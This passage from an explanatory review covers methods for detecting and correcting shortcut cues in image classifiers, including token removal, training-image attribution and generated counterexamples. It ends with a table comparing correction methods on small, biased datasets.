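Achara and colleagues tested two architectures on photographs of faces and birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. They had biased the training data, and the gaps in accuracy were 24 to 42 percentage points. The patterns often made sense. For example, when the task was to recognise blond hair, the task cells were mostly in the hair and the shortcut cells mostly in the clothing or background. The patterns also helped predict errors. The fifth of the images with the highest predicted risk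 contained clearly more than a fifth of the mistakes.

The masking tests were less convincing. Masking an eighth of the grid, chosen from the shortcut cells of each image's group, narrowed the gap in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and architecture. In one of those three, masking random cells worked about as well, and in another, masking task cells worked about as well. Masking was clearly successful for a vision transformer on chest X-rays, where masking shortcut cells narrowed the gap by 7 points and masking random cells widened it by 23.

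A different intervention, which weakened the shortcut cells inside the network and strengthened the task cells, narrowed the gap in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Much of the benefit could come from the strengthening, so this is only indirect evidence that the shortcut cells were identified correctly. Weakening only the shortcut cells didn't reliably help on tissue samples or skin lesions. The attribute there was the source of the image, which can affect colour and texture across the whole picture.

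The method also needs balanced data with labels for the attribute, and anyone who has such data can measure the model's accuracy on each group directly. It is therefore more useful for locating a known bias than for discovering one.

### Discarding tokens

Vision transformers make it possible to remove part of an image without painting over it. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and can process any number of tokens. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to look for influential patches outside the object:

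1. Run the network on all 196 tokens and record its confidence in the correct class.
2. Remove one token at a time, run the network again and record how much the confidence falls.
3. Divide the largest fall from a token outside the object's box by the largest fall from a token inside it.

A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second score uses averages instead of the largest values.

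The three transformers they tested on ImageNet photographs had the same architecture but different training. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes filled almost the whole picture. On the 26,317 images that all three transformers classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.35 for a method called DINO and 0.68 for one called MAE. On images that at least one transformer got wrong, the averages were between 0.83 and 0.94. Some of the images with high ratios had watermarks that influenced the network more than the object did.

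But a high ratio often has a more ordinary cause. Ping-pong balls had one of the highest average ratios, partly because the ball may fill only one token, so the network has to use the rest of the scene. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few plants, so the rest of the field counted as background. In mammograms, the method highlighted fat tissue in the chest, outside the breast. A person still has to look at each case and decide whether the network should be using that information.

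The method can also miss a cue because it removes only one token at a time. If a watermark covers four patches and the network can recognise it from any one of them, removing one patch may change almost nothing. Kang and colleagues note that their score leaves out higher-order interactions.

### Looking in the training images

All of the methods so far examine images given to the finished network, so they can miss a cue that is absent from the image, as with the sheep that lacked the red patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for the cause in the training images:

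1. Calculate how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on the test image.
2. Do the same for each training image. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning from that training image helps with the test image. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts.
3. Pick the training images with the strongest effect.
4. Calculate how this effect responds to small changes in each pixel of those images, and draw the result as a heatmap.

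For a simple linear model, a prediction can be traced exactly to the training data. Suppose the model has to learn y = x₁ + x₂, but only one training example has a nonzero x₂. The prediction for the point (0, 3) then traces back entirely to that example's x₂ value.

The calculation is approximate in a real network. Aziz Bacha and Thomas George, who developed the method, tested it with a ResNet-18 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One training photograph showed both a person and a dog. Its heatmap highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog. They also checked the maps by masking parts of training images and retraining the network.

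The user needs the training images, which the developers of a public model may not have released. The method also explains one answer at a time, so it works best when there is an error to investigate, and a spurious cue that is also in the test data may not cause one. Because the last step uses gradients, the map could also exaggerate conspicuous marks, as an ordinary heatmap does.

### Generating counterexamples

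Heatmaps also handle some cues badly even when the cue is in the image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that heatmaps can miss a network's sensitivity to size, position or colour. Their alternative is to change the image until the network changes its mind:

1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer.
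2. A teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the new image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the network was responding to something irrelevant. The new image goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the larger dataset. The share of new images that the teacher accepts is a measure of progress.

Suppose the network classifies a face as not smiling, and the generator edits the image to flip that prediction. The teacher accepts the edit if it turns up the corners of the mouth. If the edit only makes the watermark bolder, the teacher rejects it, and comparing the two images reveals the cue. The teacher needs to know what a smile looks like but doesn't need to suspect the watermark, which is an advantage over editing images by hand.

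Bender and colleagues used five datasets, including squares, faces and tissue samples. The most realistic one contained microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The network had to tell early follicles from growing ones. This distinction depends on the layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger.

The method takes a lot of work if the teacher is a person. Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods generated four new images for every original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. The teacher was a model trained on unbiased data, so the results don't show how well people would do as teachers. A user who had unbiased data could train the network directly on that data.

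The method failed on one version of the tissue data, in which the colour cast was rare in one class and present in half the images of the other. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% after retraining, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

### Which corrections worked with little data

If a network improves after a correction aimed at one cue, that is some evidence that the cue was causing errors. Delzer and Bender reimplemented generated counterexamples and four other correction methods, all of which need labels for the cue:

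- *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- *Group DRO* gives more weight in training to groups with a high loss.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the cue from those without it, then removes that direction.
- *RR-ClArC* penalises the network for responding to that direction.

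Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images. The rare groups had eight training images and two validation images each. These are the average group accuracies on new images when the methods had the correct labels, in per cent:

| Dataset | No correction | Generated counterexamples | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
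| Smiling | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Tissue, cue tied to both classes | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, cue rare in one class | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Generated counterexamples did best on six of the nine datasets, three of which are not in the table. But Delzer and Bender also helped to develop that method, so this isn't an independent check. The method also had an advantage because its teacher was trained on unbiased data. Reweighting was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender used 32 of the original training images so that every method had the same data. The network already classified most of these correctly, so it had little left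 to learn from them. On the follicles, where reweighting had 372 images, it raised accuracy by 10 points.

They then replaced the correct labels with labels from SpRAy wherever it had produced usable ones. RR-ClArC lost the most accuracy, falling from 68.7% to 57.0% on smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on follicles, the latter below the uncorrected network. But on the squares its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, even though SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the correct ones. With two validation images in each rare group, choosing the best version of a network is largely luck, and they corrected only one network per dataset, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.
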